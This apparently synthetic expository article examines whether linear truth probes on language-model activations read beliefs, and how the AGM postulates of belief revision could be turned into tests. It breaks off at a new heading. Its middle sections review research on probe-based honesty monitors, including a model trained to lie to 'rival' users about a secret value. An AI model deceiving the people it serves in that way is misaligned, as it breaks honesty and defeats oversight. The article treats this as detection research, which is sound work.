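# Testing whether language models' internal belief updates obey the postulates of rational belief revision

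## Truth probes and the theory of belief revision

Belief revision theory is a branch of logic and philosophy that studies how an ideal agent should change its beliefs when it accepts new information. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed it since the 1970s, with human inquirers and databases in mind. Truth probes, which are much newer, are classifiers, usually linear, that take a language model's internal activity while it processes a statement and return a score for how true the model represents that statement to be. Adding a premise before the statement in the model's input can change the score. Belief revision theory already has exact conditions on how a rational agent's beliefs change when it learns something, and these conditions might serve as tests of what the probe measures.

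### Reading a truth score from activations

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a "residual stream" at each token position, which is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear projection and adds its output back through another. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Because the vector has many dimensions (hundreds in small models, tens of thousands in large ones), it can hold different pieces of information along different directions with little interference. The activations that truth probes use are usually snapshots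 of this vector at one layer and one token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, each snapshot is a list of 4,096 numbers.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the practice of fitting a small linear classifier to such snapshots. They trained one classifier for each layer of image-recognition networks, without changing the networks themselves. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. A layer cannot add information about the picture that the previous layer lacked, so they interpreted the drop as the information becoming easier for a linear classifier to read. Likewise, a truth probe that fails at one layer shows that truth is not linearly readable there, but the model may still have the information.

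In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained such a classifier on true and false statements. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network with three hidden layers, trained on activations from five depths of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not rely on cues specific to one topic. Much of the later work uses a linear probe, which has no hidden layers and can do very little computation of its own.

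The procedure of Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, is typical of how researchers fit one now. They collect statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and run the model on each. They record the residual-stream vector h at the final token, here always the full stop, because a model of this type only looks backwards and the last position is the one with access to the whole sentence. They subtract the average vector μ of the training set. Logistic regression then finds a weight vector w for which

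p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out high on the true statements and low on the false ones. The vector w is the "truth direction", and the probe score p is the position of the activation along that direction, squashed into the range from 0 to 1.

Experimental evidence also supports reading activations at the end of the sentence. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced the model's activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacements at the end of the statement and at its closing punctuation were among the few that pushed the model towards answering TRUE.

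Marks and Tegmark also proposed a simpler way to find the direction, called mass-mean probing, which needs no optimisation. The direction is the difference θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ between the mean activations of the true and false statements, and the probe is σ(θ · x), where x is the centred activation. They prefer this method for a geometric reason. If the statements also vary in some other feature whose direction is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression tilts its weight vector to cancel the interference. The tilt helps it classify the training data, but the vector no longer points along the truth direction. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, the tilt improves accuracy, so they restore it with the inverse covariance matrix, σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x). On the larger models, mass-mean probing and logistic regression classify about equally well. Marks and Tegmark also added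 or subtracted the directions inside the model to make it label false statements TRUE and true ones FALSE, and mass-mean directions did this better than the alternatives in seven of eight conditions.

Both methods need labels, and people can only label what they know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to do without them, contrast-consistent search. It starts from yes-no questions. For each question they write two statements, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No", and record the activations of both. One obvious difference between the two is just the final word, so they subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from the "Yes" group and the mean of all the "No" activations from the "No" group. They then fit a sigmoid probe p by minimising the sum of two losses, averaged over the pairs:

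- the consistency loss, [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]², which is zero when the scores of a statement and its opposite add up to 1;
- the confidence loss, min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}², which is zero when at least one of the two scores is 0.

Both losses are needed, because a probe that returned 0.5 for every statement would satisfy the consistency loss, and one that returned 0 for every statement would satisfy the confidence loss. Even together, they don't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

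Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Those models are small and old by now, but one of the experiments shows why people hope to use probes to build an honesty monitor, a system that compares a model's output with what its activations indicate. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on the same model barely changed, going from 82.1% to 83.8%.

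Contrast-consistent search also builds in a requirement of rationality, because its consistency loss trains the probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one, as a coherent agent would. When the probe's scores meet this requirement, the result is partly due to how the probe was fitted rather than to the model.

Researchers mostly report a probe's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe with a value near 0 separates the two groups almost perfectly but ranks the false items above the true ones. Poulis and colleagues found this reversal when they fitted probes to plain statements about cities and applied them to negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia").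 In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was close to 0 on the negated statements, although the same probes were nearly perfect on the plain ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Their explanation is that the early direction depends on whether the sentence contains a "not", and that a direction for truth itself takes over only deeper in the network.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the statements. If a premise raised every score in a test set by 0.2, the AUROC would not change, even though many statements might have gone from disbelieved to believed. Tests of belief revision therefore have to use the scores themselves.

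Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed that a one-layer model can develop a truth direction just from learning to predict text. In their training data, true statements occur alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones, so a network that encodes whether the text so far is true can better predict the rest. The model first memorises individual facts, in a few steps, and only with longer training comes to separate true from false along a line. They found a matching pattern in pretrained language models, but the toy model shows only one way a truth direction could arise and does not establish that it arose this way in large models. If it did, it would be unsurprising that truth scores respond to context, because the direction would have formed to carry information from earlier statements to later ones.

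### Belief sets and how they change

When new information contradicts what someone believes, logic alone does not determine which belief they should give up. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) adapts a textbook example in which someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that John and Pedro are compatriots. These beliefs seem to imply that Massaguassú is in Portugal. The person then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. The old beliefs and the new one cannot all be true, so the person has to give up at least one of them.

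The standard treatment of such cases is the AGM model, named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Their paper *On the logic of theory change* (1985) gave a general account of removing a statement from a theory and of adding one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson came to the problem from studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors from studying conditional sentences.

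The model represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K. For any set of sentences A, Cn(A) is the set of all its logical consequences. The operator Cn has three properties: Cn(A) always includes A, adding premises never removes consequences, and applying Cn a second time adds nothing. K is a belief set when it contains all its logical consequences, that is, when K = Cn(K).

Three operations change a belief set.

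- **Expansion**, K+p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing. Formally K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- **Contraction**, K÷p, adds nothing and removes enough for p no longer to follow.
- **Revision**, K∗p, adds p and removes whatever has to go for the result to be consistent.

Expansion is the easy operation, and it works well as long as p fits with the old beliefs. When p contradicts them, expansion is a disaster. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so K+p becomes the whole language and the agent believes every sentence and its negation. Revision avoids this by making room first. The recipe goes by the name of the Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi:

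K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p

To revise its beliefs by p, an agent first contracts them by the negation of p, then expands them by p. For example, to accept that Massaguassú is in Brazil, the agent first gives up enough beliefs that it is no longer committed to Massaguassú being elsewhere, then adds the new fact. Huber (2013) writes in *Belief Revision I* that all the difficulty is in the contraction.

The AGM construction of contraction, called partial meet, starts with the largest subsets of K from which the unwanted sentence does not follow. In the example, one subset might keep Pedro's birthplace and drop the claim that the two men are compatriots, while another does the reverse. The construction then selects the best subsets by some standard and keeps only what they have in common. The standard comes from outside logic. One option is to order beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how reluctant the agent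 is to give each one up. In Huber's example, Sophia believes that Tuesday will be wet, that Wednesday will be sunny, and that forecasters never get the weather wrong. She then hears a forecast of rain for both days. If her belief about Wednesday is the least entrenched of the three, she drops it.

### The six basic postulates

Instead of prescribing one way to revise, the AGM model lists conditions that any rational way must meet. These are the six basic ones.

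| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | Whatever follows from the revised beliefs is already among them. |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | After revising by p, the agent believes p. |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | Revision adds nothing beyond what p and the old beliefs together imply. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If p does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent just adds it and loses nothing. |
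| Consistency | If p is consistent, K∗p is consistent | A premise that does not contradict itself never leaves the agent with contradictory beliefs. |
| Extensionality | If (p ↔ q) ∈ Cn(∅), then K∗p = K∗q | Logically equivalent premises lead to the same revised beliefs. |

Extensionality is also called irrelevance of syntax, because it makes the wording of a premise irrelevant as long as the logical content stays the same. Closure, unlike the other postulates, applies to any belief set, before or after a change. Philosophers dispute the success postulate most, because some claims are so implausible that a reasonable agent might reject them whatever the source.

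An operation satisfies all six postulates if and only if the Levi identity yields it from some partial meet contraction. So if an agent violates any of the postulates, no choice of which beliefs to keep would make its updates an AGM revision.

An agent can satisfy all six postulates and still lose beliefs it had no reason to give up, even though people usually describe AGM revision as minimal change. Inclusion and vacuity determine the outcome when p is compatible with K, but they place almost no constraint on it when p contradicts K, because K+p is then the whole language and every set of sentences is a subset of that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the extreme case of an agent that responds to any contradiction by discarding all its old beliefs and keeping only p and its consequences. This agent satisfies the postulates, but on learning that Massaguassú is in Brazil, it would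 also forget that Paris is in France. A test meant to catch such losses needs an extra relevance condition, and logicians have proposed several.

The six postulates also cover only a single change. When the sun shines on Tuesday, Sophia has to revise her beliefs again. The theory specified her new belief set but not a new entrenchment ordering, so it doesn't determine whether she should conclude that she misheard the forecast or that she trusted it too much. Repeated revision therefore needs additional postulates.

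### What an agent is committed to

A belief set K is infinite. Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* also has in K the sentence that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it, along with endless others that nobody has ever thought. Levi answered the charge that this is absurd by saying that K lists an agent's commitments. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, separates three things that "Jones believes that Bill is the father of Joe" can mean. Jones may have a commitment that obliges him to think and act accordingly. He may have the dispositions that go with it, such as answering "yes" if asked and including Joe in a party for all of Bill's children. Or he may be manifesting one of those dispositions at the moment, by giving the answer or thinking the thought. A person who fails to live up to a commitment, through poor memory, limited computing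 power or emotional upset, still has the commitment and is obliged to do better.

The AGM postulates govern commitments, but a probe score comes from one pass of the model over one piece of text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, liken what their probes pick up to "a kind of occurrent belief", one that is active at that moment, which is the furthest from commitment on Levi's list. A low score on a remote consequence of the premises therefore need not mean that the revision went wrong, since the model may not have worked the consequence out. Poulis and colleagues report a similar problem in tests without premises. They find that truth directions are reliable for simple recall of facts but break down when the truth of a statement depends on computing and storing intermediate results, as in arithmetic with several steps. This is roughly the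 limited computing power that Levi describes. It is a less plausible explanation when the consequence is one easy step away, and it does not account for a low score on the premise itself.

### Learning about the world and learning that it changed

Everything so far concerns new information about a world that stays the same. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) distinguishes this case, called revision, from the case where the world itself has changed, for which it reserves the word "update". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells her that there is a book on the table, she should revise her beliefs and conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells her that a book has just been put on the table, she should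 update her beliefs but conclude nothing about the magazine, which may be lying next to the book. One way to keep revision and update apart is to attach a time to every sentence, so that "not both" applies to the earlier time and the news of the added book to the later one.

This can mislead anyone who uses the postulates as tests. The sentence "there is a book on the table" is compatible with what the agent believed, so vacuity requires her to conclude that there is no magazine. Suppose a language model instead reads that somebody has just put a book down, and its probe score for "there is no magazine on the table" stays low. That score would be right, but the model would seem to violate vacuity if the tester had coded the premise without its time. Premises in ordinary text often report events, so a fair test has to make clear that the new sentence describes the same moment as the old beliefs.

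Schouten and colleagues collect the kind of data such a test needs. They take a premise, for instance that four children are playing in some water, and a hypothesis, that the children are wet, and read the probe score of the hypothesis with and without the premise before it. They point out that a model could treat the premise as true because the text asserts it, or could disregard the assertion and rely on its own prior estimate of whether the premise is true. An agent that meets the success postulate does the former. Probe scores are numbers, whereas AGM beliefs are all-or-nothing, so the comparison needs a rule for when a score counts as belief. Given such a rule, a researcher can add a premise to the context, record whether the scores of the premise, its negation, its consequences and unrelated statements change, and check whether the postulates allow each result.

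## Whether a truth probe reads a belief

The AGM postulates apply to beliefs. If a probe score measures something else, such as how often people write a sentence, a score that breaks a postulate is no evidence about how well the model revises its beliefs. Schouten and colleagues remark that researchers describe truth probes as getting at a model's "knowledge" or "beliefs". To justify that description, researchers have to show that language models have something like beliefs, and that the probe detects them rather than another property that correlates with truth in its training data.

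### When the norms of rationality apply

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she violates norms of rationality that apply to her, while a toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it. A language model with a probe score of 0.9 for both a sentence and its negation could be either.

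A language model needs to do more than carry information to have beliefs. A dictionary and tracks in the snow both carry information about the world, but neither believes anything. Representing the world is not enough either, because imagination does that too. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but would be mistaken to believe it. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, which Hofweber and colleagues express by calling truth the standard of correctness for belief.

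By this standard, a pre-trained model, which has only learned to predict text, has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. The function of those states is to help predict the next token, and a false but simple picture of the world could do that well. There is also no reason to require such a model to be coherent, since the text it learns from contradicts itself. Fine-tuning can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they help the model answer truthfully, so being true becomes part of their function. The states should then also be consistent, since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera feed, or training text chosen for its truth, might have the same effect. They concede that raters reward what they believe to be true, which weakens the argument.

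On this view, the same probe scores can mean different things in different models. If a probe gives high scores to both a sentence and its negation in a pre-trained model, the model may be accurately modeling contradictory text. A fine-tuned model is harder to judge because it is still partly a model of its pre-training text, which could be the source of its inconsistencies. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on text whose coherence the experimenter controls, to separate inconsistencies that come from the text from those that don't.

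Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this type in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They trained a language model from scratch on noisy sentences generated from Wikidata, fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, and then changed single facts in the language model's weights. The Bayesian model gave the exact probabilities an ideal agent would have after each change. The language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these, and the edits carried over poorly to related beliefs. This result counts against methods of editing weights, but it doesn't show how a model handles a premise in its input, where the model itself processes the new information and its weights stay the same.

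Hofweber and colleagues doubt that norms for changing beliefs apply to present language models. The standard Bayesian norm is conditionalization, which sets the probability of X after learning E to the earlier probability of X given E. Applying it requires knowing what counts as evidence, which they find unclear for a system that does not perceive anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are slightly more open to such norms. They say that a model can learn from its prompt and that it may be reasonable to expect some stability between its beliefs before and after, but they leave the question open. They add that philosophers accept constraints on beliefs at a single time more widely than constraints on how beliefs change.

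This matters more for some postulates than for others. Consistency and closure describe the beliefs an agent ends up with, and Hofweber and colleagues hold that norms of this type apply to a truth-directed model regardless of how it reached its current state. Inclusion and vacuity compare the agent's beliefs before and after the change, and these two and success all assume that the agent has learned the premise. The case for calling a fine-tuned model irrational is therefore fairly strong if it ends up with contradictory scores, but weaker if it only loses an old belief that the premise did not contradict.

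Hofweber and colleagues also define a degree of belief, or credence, that needs no probe. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and let as(p) be the total probability it gives to replies that assent, such as "yes" or "indeed", and ds(p) the total for replies that dissent. Then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

The ratio excludes evasive replies. The definition does not force the credences of p and ¬p to add up to 1, so it allows a model to be incoherent. But it covers only what they call revealed belief, and they say it will not work for a model that has learned to lie, which is the case people want probes for. When the model has no reason to lie, though, this credence is an independent figure to compare with the probe score.

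### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for judging whether a pattern a probe has found in the activations is belief-like. A pattern can satisfy each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The decoded values are mostly correct on settled facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence.** The values are logically consistent, or obey the laws of probability, and they stay the same when a sentence changes its wording but keeps its meaning. They also extend to compound sentences.
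- **Uniformity.** The same way of decoding works across subjects. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers fails.
- **Use.** The model uses the pattern as a belief when it determines its output.

No single criterion is sufficient. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate on their original datasets, which had no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even with some negated sentences in the training data. More varied data helps only partly, because a test of accuracy has to use settled facts, and on settled facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Coherence does not rule out these properties, because they also behave roughly like truth under negation. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak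 evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's finding that plain and negated statements can have different truth directions.

A researcher can test whether a model uses the pattern by altering it and observing what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model recommending an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If an intervention shifts its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends the newspaper, the activation was probably working as a belief. This test is hard to interpret because behaviour depends on a model's aims as well as its beliefs. True beliefs are useful both to a model that aims to inform and to one that aims to deceive, but the two models would use them to produce opposite outputs.

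Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on single attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering activations along the probe directions reliably changed later behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains, which is evidence of uniformity. Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence with calibrated probes and by probing across datasets, and found it was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads. They conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

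Their weakest result concerns coherence, the criterion closest to the postulates, and this creates a circularity. If coherence is part of what makes a representation a belief, then a flagrant violation of the consistency postulate could mean either that the model revises irrationally or that the probe was never reading a belief. If every violation were read the second way, no experiment could find an incoherent believer. Herrmann and Levinstein partly answer this by requiring only enough coherence to make talk of belief useful, as with people. A tester can also avoid the circularity by establishing accuracy, uniformity and use separately, and by measuring coherence with no premise in the context before measuring how a premise changes it.

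### One believer or many

Even a good belief probe doesn't settle whose belief it reads. Hase and colleagues ask whether a language model has a single set of beliefs, or expresses different agents' beliefs depending on the context. They also ask whether it is more like a database that passively stores what people have put into it. The AGM model assumes one agent with one belief set K. If a premise causes the model to express a different agent's beliefs, the scores before and after belong to different agents, so the change between them isn't a belief revision and the postulates don't apply to it.

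*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how models keep a character's belief separate from reality. Given the text "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red", a capable model answers "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. The paper finds two separable mechanisms behind this: a slot that holds the value (here the colour) and a router that selects the belief or the reality according to the question. In three models, swapping the slot's contents between belief and reality moved the readout 87% to 95% of the way to the swapped value, against a floor of 3%. The router did not transfer in this way. So the slot seems not to record whose belief it holds. If truth works similarly, a probe could return a character's belief and the model's own on the same scale, with no way to distinguish them. The result may not carry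 over, because a truth probe need not read from this slot and the truth of a sentence is a different sort of value from a colour.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) provides more direct evidence about truth probes. It describes tests on Llama 3.3 70B in which the true answer conflicts with another property a probe might track. On such data, a probe that tracks truth should have an AUROC near 1, and one that tracks the other property should be near 0. When truth conflicted with how likely the text was, a truth probe in the style of Marks and Tegmark scored 0.982, which is good evidence that it wasn't just measuring likelihood. When truth conflicted with what an assigned persona would believe, the same probe scored 0.621, which is above chance but far below the score expected of a probe that reads the model's own view regardless of persona.

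### Truth and the prescribed answer

People usually fit truth probes on tasks where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, so the true answer is also the answer the task calls for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that this overlap can be badly misleading.

The experiments use a small game in which the system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. The model answers with one of two letters, and the prompt sets which letter stands for which value separately on each trial, so neither letter consistently marks the true value. The probe is a logistic regression on the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer.

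On every ally trial, the true bit equals the prescribed answer. If the probe is fitted only to ally trials, training it to find the truth therefore uses exactly the same labels as training it to find the prescribed answer, and produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Neither the training data nor accuracy on further ally trials can determine which of the two properties the score measures.

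On rival trials the two properties are opposites, and a short proof connects the results. If the labels change from the truth to the prescribed answer, every 1 becomes a 0 and every 0 becomes a 1. The AUROC is then the chance that a trial with true bit 0 outscores one with true bit 1, instead of the other way round. One of these must happen in every pair, apart from ties, which count half towards each. Therefore

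AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth).

The equation holds for any model and any layer. Jayabahu checked it in 751 combinations of set-up and layer and found a maximum deviation of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but that only confirms that the code works. A "truth probe" with an AUROC of 0.1 on lies is equally a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.9, so its low score does not show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

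In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward of 1 for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for telling a rival a falsehood, and was penalized for the reverse. After training, it lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted to ally trials had a mean AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe fitted to ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. Someone with only the ally-fitted probe might have concluded that training had taught the model to conceal the truth, even though a linear probe could still recover it.

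The mixed probe differs from a sign-reversed ally probe because it has truth labels for both ally and rival trials. A reversed probe would rank rival trials correctly but could still get ally trials wrong. The two directions had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59 in four reward-trained models, or an angle of about 54 to 58 degrees. The mixed probe had an unfair advantage because it trained on about 700 examples, compared with about 350 for the ally probe, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The result shows that the true bit was recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

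Despite aliasing, an ally-fitted probe can follow the truth instead of the prescribed answer. In two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In the models where the final-layer score collapsed, the ally-fitted probe was still perfect at some earlier layers. The labels don't determine whether a probe follows the truth or the prescribed answer, so one has to check.

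*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports a similar reversal in a different, much larger model. The probe that scored 0.982 against likelihood had an AUROC of 0.070 when truth conflicted with following instructions. The paper then fits a new probe with added questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, which is close to Jayabahu's remedy of mixed fitting.

Some evidence also suggests that probes can follow a belief when the answer departs from it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, took the answers as the models' beliefs, and pressed the models to change their answers. It then tested if a probe could detect whether the answer given under pressure matched the earlier belief. From Qwen3.5-9B upwards, one of the probes scored close to the maximum, and so did the model's own report. On some of the other models, including the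 small Qwen3.5-2B, the probe did better than the self-report. This is encouraging, though the probes were again judged against revealed belief, the answer the model gave before it was pressed.

The most important limit of Jayabahu's result is that the prompt states the secret bit. A probe that recovers the bit at the end of the prompt may be reading a copy of the input, which need not be a belief. To test this, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive rivals, a mixed probe for the inferred bit was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against copying. But the model lied on only about half of the rival trials in one replication, and three attempts to train a model to lie reliably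 about inferred bits failed. The near-zero score for a model that always lies has therefore been shown only for stated bits.

The mixed probe also did not do well on the criterion of use. Adding its direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In the instructed Gemma model, the mixed direction moved the rate of truthful answers (when the true bit was 1) between 0.365 and 0.524, and the ally-fitted direction moved it between 0.161 and 0.929. The mixed probe therefore had less effect on the answers, although it detected truth better. This is consistent with a model that uses the prescribed answer to produce its output while the truth is still available in its activations. However, each intervention pushed every trial the same way, so it could also have worked by favouring one answer.

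### Frozen and refitted probes

Tests of belief revision compare scores across contexts, so researchers must choose between keeping one probe throughout and fitting a new one for each context. Jayabahu compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 versions of the system prompt that differed in how they told the model to deceive rivals. One version served as the reference for a frozen probe, and each of the other 14 also had its own probe. All the probes were fitted to ally trials.

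With the frozen probe, the AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000 across the 14 prompts, and no prompt reversed the model's representation of the truth. With refitted probes, the range was 0.080 to 1.000, which makes it look as if some prompts did. For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. Differences in behaviour do not explain the spread in refitted scores. The model lied to rivals at nearly the same rate under two of the prompts, 0.803 and 0.805, but the refitted scores were 0.998 and 0.080.

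A tester who refits the probe after every premise could therefore report a large belief revision when only the probe has changed. Freezing the probe keeps its scores comparable, but they are meaningful only while the truth direction stays close to where the probe was fitted. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the stated-bit game unchanged to inferred bits in the reward-trained Gemma model, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted to the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24.

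### How context turns and lengthens the truth vector

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far the direction moves. They used four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and statements that come with a relevant passage, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. For each statement they told the model to write a text supporting it or a text refuting it, with or without the passage. They took the activation just before the first generated token and labelled it true or false according to whether the text would be on the right side. The truth vector is the difference

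v = a(true) − a(false),

and they compared v with and without the passage by the angle θ between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths.

In the early layers, the two vectors were almost at right angles. The angle fell sharply to a minimum above zero, around layer 15 in the two larger models and layers 20 to 25 in the smaller ones, then levelled off or rose again. Passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it, and in three of the four models the angle for contradicting passages kept growing in the later layers.

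Context also tended to lengthen the vector, though less consistently. At the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the vector averaged 1.34 times its length without context when the passage agreed with the model's knowledge, and 1.20 times when the passage contradicted it. On political fact-checks, Mistral-Nemo-12B's vector shrank to 0.85 times its length without context. Relevant passages differed from random text mainly in how much they changed the angle in the larger models and the length in the smaller ones. Neither the change in angle nor the change in length consistently predicted how the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" would change.

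When a premise turns or lengthens the truth vector, a frozen probe's scores can change as if the model's beliefs had changed. Suppose the probe points along the truth vector measured without context. If a premise turns the vector by 60 degrees without changing its length, the gap between true and false statements along the probe halves, because cos 60° = 0.5. If a premise lengthens the vector by a factor of 1.34 without turning it, and the midpoint between true and false statements does not move, a statement that scored σ(1) = 0.73 now scores σ(1.34) = 0.79. A tester might read the first change as lost confidence and the second as support from the premise, even if neither premise is relevant to the statement.

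It is uncertain how far this applies to truth itself, because Adarsh and colleagues computed their vectors from instructed answers. For any one statement, the two prompts behind v differ only in whether they ask the model to support or refute it. The truth label decides which activation comes first in the subtraction, so it affects only the sign of v. The sign never affects the length of v, and it cancels out of the angle as long as the label is the same with and without the passage. Both measurements would therefore come out the same if every truth label in the data were wrong. Adarsh and colleagues report that steering along these vectors reliably flips the model's output, but steering along a direction for the instructed answer would do that too. Their experiment establishes that context changes how the model represents the side it is about to take, but not whether a direction fitted to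 plain statements turns as much.

### What to check before testing a postulate

Mixed fitting is the obvious protection against aliasing, but a test of revision limits which cases the training data can include. For example, the test might check whether a model comes to believe that Paris is in Australia when a prompt asserts it. If the probe is trained on such cases labelled "true", the results will tend to confirm the success postulate, and if the cases are labelled "false", the results will tend to refute it. The training data should therefore use other cases, such as instructed lies and negated facts, to separate truth from the prescribed answer, from likelihood and from the presence of a "not", and leave asserted falsehoods for the test.

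The probe should then stay frozen, and each context should include true and false anchor statements that are unrelated to the premise. If the probe still scores "Paris is in France" near 0.95 and "Paris is in Australia" near 0.05 after a premise about a cup, a change in the score for the cup is unlikely to come from a shift in the truth direction. If the anchor scores change too, the premise may have disturbed unrelated beliefs, or the truth direction may have shifted away from the probe's. A second probe, refitted in the new context on a separate set of anchors, can help distinguish these cases. If it ranks the original anchors correctly where the frozen probe no longer does, the model has probably kept its beliefs and the direction has shifted.

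Coherence also needs a baseline. If the scores for a sentence and its negation already add up to 1.3 with nothing in the context, a sum of 1.3 after a premise should not be attributed to the revision. Contrast-consistent search trains the probe to make these sums equal 1, so it cannot supply this baseline. Steering along the probe's direction should also change the model's answers in the contexts used for the test. Jayabahu's mixed probe shows that perfect decoding does not guarantee this.

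Tests of the success postulate need one more precaution because they put a premise in the prompt and then read the score of that same premise, as the secret-bit game does. A high score may come from a copy of the text. A high score for an unstated consequence that the model has to work out is better evidence that it has accepted the premise.

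## Turning the postulates into tests on probe scores

Most researchers who have tested belief revision in language models have looked at the models' answers. Their experiments are a useful starting point for tests on activations, because both kinds of test require the same work to turn a postulate into a question with a right answer.

### Tests of answers

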